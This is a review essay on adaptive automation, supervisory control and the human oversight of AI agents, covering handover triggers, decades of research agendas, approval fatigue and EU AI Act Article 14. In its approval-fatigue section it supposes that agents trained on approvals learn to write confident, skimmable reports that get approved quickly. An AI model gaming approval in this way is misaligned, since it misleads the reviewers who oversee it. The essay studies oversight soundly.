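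A system is adaptive in Inagaki's sense only if it has criteria for changing who does what. Suppose an air traffic controller sends a crew to a runway that has no equipment for automatic landings. The pilots have to take over from the autopilot, but this isn't adaptive automation, because the change isn't based on whether it will improve safety or keep the workload manageable.

Several things can trigger a change. An event trigger responds to something in the outside world, such as an engine fire. A state trigger responds to the operator's condition, such as brain activity that suggests overload. A performance trigger responds to the operator's results, such as a run of missed signals. Designers can also let the operator decide, in which case researchers call the automation adaptable.

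Some experiments used temporary manual control to reduce complacency. According to Cabrall and colleagues, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy found in 1996 that people monitored an automated task better after controlling it manually for a while. Scallen, Hancock and Duley switched between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. People performed better with the shorter cycles but had to work harder, and the researchers warned that very short cycles disrupt people who have several tasks.

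A more sophisticated rule for returning control to the operator isn't necessarily better than a fixed schedule. In a driving simulator, Merat and colleagues (2014) compared a car that returned control at fixed intervals with one that did so once the driver had looked away from the road for long enough. Drivers controlled the car better after the fixed intervals because they could prepare for them, whereas the other system returned control when they were least ready.

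Performance triggers also sometimes increased workload, fatigue and anxiety in experiments by Sauer and colleagues, cited in Johnson's *Teaming With Technology* (2025). An operator may feel that the machine is correcting her. If it takes over whenever she does badly, she also gets less practice at what she finds hardest.

Johnson's paper is a meta-analysis of 35 studies, from 2000 to 2025, that compared adaptive automation with fixed automation or manual work. The table gives the average effects in standard deviations, and a positive number always means an improvement:

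| Outcome | Effect (g) | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Trust | 0.40 | Not stated |

These numbers are encouraging but deserve little weight. Johnson gives only approximate figures and doesn't list the 35 studies, so other researchers can't check the calculations. In the methods section, Johnson promises statistics on how much the studies disagreed, but the results don't include them. All three intervals are exactly 0.50 wide, which would be a strange coincidence for three different outcomes. Two links in the reference list also have tags indicating that they came from ChatGPT, which is another reason to want to see the data, though it doesn't discredit the analysis.

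Even if the numbers are right, they combine two comparisons that a designer needs to keep separate. Some studies used manual work as the baseline, so some of the drop in workload could come from having any automation at all. Johnson also reports that state triggers worked best and performance triggers worst, but gives no figures for either.

There is even less evidence on skills, because only two of the studies had people do the task by hand afterwards. One found no difference between adaptive and fixed automation, and the other found a slight decline after adaptive automation. Johnson nevertheless concludes that well-designed adaptive automation protects skills.

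### Removing the supervisor's role

All of these remedies assume that someone will keep supervising. Cabrall and colleagues sorted ideas for keeping drivers engaged into six groups, one of which is to avoid the supervisory role. They then searched all fields for research on keeping operators attentive, and three raters classified the conclusions of 34 publications. For each publication, each rater gave one point to the group that fitted best and half a point to the second best.

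| Remedy | Example | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the supervisory role | Skip cars that need constant supervision | 3.0 |
| Supervise less automation, or for less time | Return control to the driver at intervals | 33.5 |
| Change how the driver experiences the role | Let the driver and the car steer together | 5.5 |
| Shape behaviour | Training, selection and rewards | 23.5 |
| Support the driver's thinking | Show clearly what the automation is doing | 34.0 |
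| Use information from the surroundings | Show the gap to the car ahead | 32.0 |

Avoiding the supervisory role received points in only two of the 34 publications. Letting the driver and the car steer together also scored low, although Mulder, Abbink and Boer had found in a simulator study that guiding forces on the steering wheel improved safety while the driver kept steering.

The points measure how often researchers recommend a remedy, not how well it works. They are also rough, since all three raters agreed on the best-fitting remedy for only six publications, and only two of the 34 dealt with cars. The search was a poor way to find arguments against the role. It used the phrases "keeping engagement in supervisory control" and "keeping attention in supervisory control", and researchers who want to abolish the role have little reason to discuss how to keep people attentive in it. Cabrall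 and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that some researchers may also consider the idea of abolishing it too obvious, or too late now that the cars are on sale.

In 2018, Banks and colleagues analysed videos of people using Tesla's Autopilot on the road and proposed that a driver should either keep control of the steering or the speed, or have no part in controlling the car at all. But a driver who has to steer loses much of the relief that partial automation offers, and a car without a supervisor must handle every failure by itself. Carmakers have not settled the matter either. Cabrall and colleagues listed Ford among the companies that had chosen to skip cars requiring constant supervision, but Ford later sold BlueCruise, which requires it.

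## Unsolved design problems in research reviews since 1984

For more than forty years, researchers have listed what designers of supervisory control systems still need to know, and several problems have stayed on the lists throughout. In February 1983, nine experts met for two days at a US National Research Council workshop to discuss how to run experiments on supervisory control and what designers needed from researchers. Sheridan and Hennessy edited the report, published in 1984. About twenty years later, while the Pentagon was planning to link its forces through a shared information network, Cummings and colleagues identified ten problems for military command. *History and future of human-automation interaction* (Janssen, Donker and colleagues, 2019) named three lasting research themes and five emerging ones. In 2026, Mitchell and colleagues reviewed the difficulties of supervising AI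 agents.

| Problem | Sheridan and Hennessy | Cummings and colleagues | Janssen and colleagues | Mitchell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing the work | How to allocate functions | Levels of automation, adaptive automation | Lasting theme | Which actions need approval |
| Keeping attention | Controlling too rarely or too often | Overload, interruptions | Lasting theme | Approval fatigue |
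| Keeping skill | Manual skill for when automation fails | A risk of too much automation | Skills that people seldom use | Loss of critical judgement |
| Calibrating trust | Criteria for trust | Too much and too little trust | Lasting theme | Overreliance |
| Predicting performance | Weak models | The point of overload | Models of mode confusion | Measuring reviewers at work |
| Responsibility | Operator, computer or designer | Accountability for weapons | Blame after accidents | Too much falls on users |
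| Untrained users | – | – | A growing group | Users who must also oversee |

The lists are not fully independent. Sheridan chaired the 1983 workshop and helped write the military list, and the other two reviews, like the 1984 report, draw on Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation". Still, the same problems have come up in power plants, military command, cars and software.

### What publication counts can show

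Janssen and colleagues also counted articles in the *International Journal of Human-Computer Studies* and its predecessor that had "automation", "automated" or "autonomous" in the title, abstract or keywords.

| Period | Articles on automation | All articles | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969–1979 | 13 | 334 | 3.9% |
| 1980–1989 | 82 | 696 | 11.8% |
| 1990–1999 | 37 | 764 | 4.8% |
| 2000–2009 | 49 | 728 | 6.7% |
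| 2010–2019 | 37 | 727 | 5.1% |
| Total | 218 | 3,249 | 6.7% |

About 25 of the articles from the first two decades dealt with automated psychological tests, and the most cited articles from the 1980s proposed ways to extract experts' knowledge for use in computers. The peak in the 1980s therefore doesn't mean that interest in supervisory control peaked then. Without the articles on tests, the share for 1969 to 1989 falls from 9 to about 7 percent, close to the 5.5 percent for the next three decades. The last period is also almost a year short, because the search took place in January 2019.

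The count shows that automation remained a fairly steady topic in one journal. It misses articles that used other words, such as "autopilot", and does not show whether research solved any problems, since a problem can disappear from a journal because somebody solved it or because researchers lost interest. Janssen and colleagues learned more by reading the titles and abstracts, which showed a shift towards robots, cars and users without professional training, though they acknowledge that this reading was subjective.

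### Who should do what

The 1984 report suggested giving well-defined tasks to the computer and ill-defined ones to the operator, as an improvement on automating everything possible. Bainbridge's objection applies to this approach too, because the operator still loses the routine work that would have prepared her for the ill-defined tasks.

Janssen and colleagues note that researchers also disagree about what a good division of work should achieve. Even one company's goals can conflict. Sheridan and Hennessy give the example of an operator who could do a job by hand to preserve her skills or leave it to the automation for efficiency. An experiment could measure both effects, but the company would still have to decide how much efficiency to give up. Sheridan and Hennessy conclude that the company needs an explicit policy, which it must also follow when it evaluates its operators.

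Automating a task can also remove information that the operator needs for the tasks she keeps. Cummings and colleagues describe two displays for assigning missiles to missions. One gave detailed information with simple filtering, while the other summarised it graphically and used an algorithm to narrow the options. In preliminary tests, military users found the detailed display too much work, but felt the graphical one left out what they needed to understand the problem fully.

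### Attention and skill

Automation is supposed to free the operator's attention, so some loss of attention is part of the benefit. Janssen and colleagues expect people in more highly automated cars to work or play until the car needs help. The usual solution is to alert the driver, but Janssen and colleagues cite studies in which people were less responsive to alerts during automated driving. A driver who notices an alert may also be confused about which tasks the car is handling. Janssen and colleagues suggest earlier warnings, which would help only with problems the car can detect in advance.

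Alerts for one task also interrupt another. According to Cummings and colleagues, operators who concentrate on a task become less sensitive to outside events, while those who stay ready for interruptions concentrate less well. During the 2003 Iraq war, US Navy ships relied on instant messaging because it was fast, but commanders struggled to extract what mattered from so many messages. Calculating the best way to divide attention may not help. In a 1991 experiment by Moray and colleagues, people given an optimal scheduling rule couldn't follow it under enough time pressure.

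The proposed remedy for skill loss has hardly changed since Bainbridge recommended a short spell of manual control in every shift. Mitchell and colleagues want people to do their underlying task regularly without AI, and to rotate between assisted and unassisted work. One obstacle is the time this takes. An hour of practice in a 40-hour week uses 2.5 percent of working time, whether or not the automation ever fails. Researchers have little evidence on how fast professionals lose skills, so an employer can't tell whether an hour is too much or too little.

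### Trust that fits the system

Participants in the 1983 workshop wanted a theory of trust. Researchers have since produced several, but designers still lack a dependable way to match an operator's trust to what a system can do.

One approach is to show the computer's confidence in its advice. Cummings and colleagues warn that people reason poorly with probabilities, so the form of the display matters. In a study of in-flight aircraft icing, McGuirl and Sarter found that showing the trend in the computer's confidence, in broad categories, worked better than showing a fixed probability. But the displayed confidence has to be accurate, and a system that can't detect its own mistake will show high confidence in a wrong answer.

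The right amount of trust also changes with circumstances. Janssen and colleagues point out that some part of a power plant is always under repair or modification, so the same alarm can indicate a real fault one day and an expected condition another.

Trust may also have little influence on what the operator does. Sheridan and Hennessy described a double bind in which an operator who receives a finished answer from a computer must either find grounds to reject it or, in effect, give up the decision. If wrongly overriding the computer would have serious consequences for her, she may follow it even when she has doubts. They preferred computers that help a person reach a decision over computers that recommend one. AI agents usually go beyond recommending and deliver finished work.

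### Predicting performance before building

Before an aircraft is built, engineers can calculate how it will respond to a gust, but not how its crew will respond when the autopilot fails. The 1984 report called the results of a decade of work on modelling human supervisors "not very promising". Most models described a single function, such as monitoring or planning. No model had been applied to more than one of three situations: starting and stopping a process, adjusting it in normal operation, and managing faults.

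The report explained the difficulty using the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen's distinction between three kinds of behaviour. Skill-based behaviour is nearly automatic, like steering. Rule-based behaviour means recognising a situation and applying a known response. Knowledge-based behaviour means working out what to do from one's goals and an understanding of the system. Researchers could model the first two but not the third, which operators need when they face an unfamiliar fault.

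Data were also hard to get. In a study of failures at nuclear plants, analysts spent nearly 120 hours on the details of the decisions in each event, and had only four major events to study. Researchers can create more failures in a simulator, but Sheridan and Hennessy insisted on experienced participants, and experience with an old design can make people worse at using a new one. They knew of no experimental method that solved this problem.

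Later work has produced useful estimates for particular tasks, such as the number of missiles one person can redirect. But Cummings and colleagues note that the point of overload depends on the task, the level of automation, the pace of events, and the operator's training and experience. A limit measured for one system may therefore be badly wrong for another.

The 1984 report also proposed a cheaper test that deserves more attention. Researchers would show designers a video of operators at work, stop it periodically and ask them what happened next. The test would reveal where designers misunderstand the operators they design for, though it wouldn't predict how well a new system will work.

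### Users without training

Pilots and reactor operators receive long training for a known set of tasks. Janssen and colleagues argued in 2019 that automation was spreading to people who had no such training and little idea of its limits, sometimes in dangerous settings such as roads.

Generative AI, which produces text, code and other content on request, automates all four stages of a task at once, for untrained people and in almost any subject. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026) argue in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* that researchers established the classic effects of automation, including the lumberjack effect, only with trained operators in bounded domains. Researchers therefore do not yet know whether those effects persist, grow stronger or change for users of generative AI.

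The point about bounded domains is stronger. In Skitka's experiments on automated advice, students could check the aid against gauges that were always right. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar area of law may have nothing comparable to check its answer against. Return-to-manual performance also doesn't apply if the user could never have done the task by hand.

The point about training needs qualifying, because most participants in the experiments behind the lumberjack effect were students, who may have more in common with chatbot users than with reactor operators. But the students had at least learned what the task was and where to look for mistakes, which many chatbot users have not.

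### Agents that change and outpace their reviewers

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approval requirements as an AI agent demonstrates its reliability. This is sensible if the agent's record still applies, but a developer can replace the agent's model overnight, whereas a power plant's controls may stay much the same for years. About 3,000 actions without a failure are enough to conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. If the developer then changes the model, or the user gives the agent harder jobs, those actions are poor evidence of how reliable the agent will be.

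Speed causes a separate problem. Mitchell and colleagues write that agents produce actions and outputs faster than people can meaningfully review them. Suppose an agent takes 10 minutes to write a change to a program and its user takes 30 minutes to review it. If the agent waits for each review, they complete 1.5 changes an hour. An agent ten times as fast raises this only to 1.9, because reviewing still takes 30 minutes. Without any review, the same speedup would raise output from 6 changes an hour to 60, so users gain more by skipping review as agents get faster.

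Better displays could shorten the review, but designers have to decide what to leave out. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people missed small but consequential errors when a display listed an agent's actions at length. A short summary is easier to read but can omit the error, and a summary written by the agent itself may be wrong.

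*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) distinguishes three ways to oversee an agent: auditing its work afterwards, monitoring it in real time and steering it. Auditing comes too late if the agent has already sent an email or deleted the only copy of a file. Monitoring and steering can prevent such actions, but they take up time the agent was supposed to save.

### Approval requests too frequent to read

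Users who receive many permission requests may stop reading them closely, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that reviews can get worse when requests are too frequent or rushed. The Singapore document says people cannot approve every action in a long chain, and recommends asking for human decisions at points chosen by an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity.

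Someone has to decide in advance which actions are risky. A rule that covers only payments and deletions will miss a harmful edit to an ordinary file.

Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors, or "canaries", in an agent's work to test whether its reviewer is paying attention. Canaries might also keep reviewers alert, since people in laboratory experiments became more careful after seeing automation fail. But measuring one person's performance this way takes time. If a reviewer catches three of five canaries in a week, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 95 percent. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to do well on the measure without reviewing better.

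They also recommend that the person who approves an agent's work should not benefit from approving it. A company can arrange this by having a colleague do the review, but someone using an agent alone can't, because she is both the reviewer and the person who wants the job finished.

Careless approval could also affect future agents. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them, agents may learn to write confident, easily skimmed reports that get approved quickly. Users would then check even less, and the next round of training data would be worse. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility, without measurements showing that it has happened. They suggest looking for it by tracking whether an agent's style changes as its users tire.

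One argument is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. A counterargument is that a search engine returns results to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that its user must authorise. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Experienced Claude Code users already approve fewer steps individually and interrupt more often, although nobody has shown that they catch more mistakes this way.

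Another objection is that better-aligned agents, which more reliably do what people intend, will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has yet demonstrated the necessary advances. Their answer omits the more likely case, in which agents improve without becoming perfect. By the earlier formula for how often to check, an agent that fails a hundredth as often would be checked a tenth as often. Oversight would become less frequent long before it became unnecessary, and the reviewer would get even less practice at finding mistakes.

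### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. An agent that writes software isn't covered just because it is an agent. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires designers to make effective oversight possible. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee a system must be able to:

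- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state

These duties did not yet apply in early December 2026. They were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to the National Law Review. For systems built into products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a European leasing association.

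The article assumes that designers can solve several of the problems researchers still list as open. Awareness of automation bias is a weak protection. In Skitka's experiments, warning students about it reduced one kind of error but left the other unchanged. In *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025), Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the law focuses on the companies that provide AI systems and so does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A stop button helps only if the overseer notices the problem in time and stopping is safe.

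Some failures can be detected only by comparing many decisions. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, expect overseers to detect violations of fundamental rights, such as discrimination, as well as malfunctions. But an overseer who reviews job applications one at a time may find each rejection reasonable, even if the system rejects qualified women more often than equally qualified men.

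The law is stricter about identifying people at a distance, for example by their faces. With some exceptions for law enforcement and border control, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each accepts 20 percent of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will accept only 4 percent. If the same resemblance misleads both, the figure could stay close to 20 percent.

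Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't specify how many errors an overseer must catch, or how a company should test this before it sells a system. Technical standards may fill the gap, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites delays in preparing those standards as one reason for postponing the rules.
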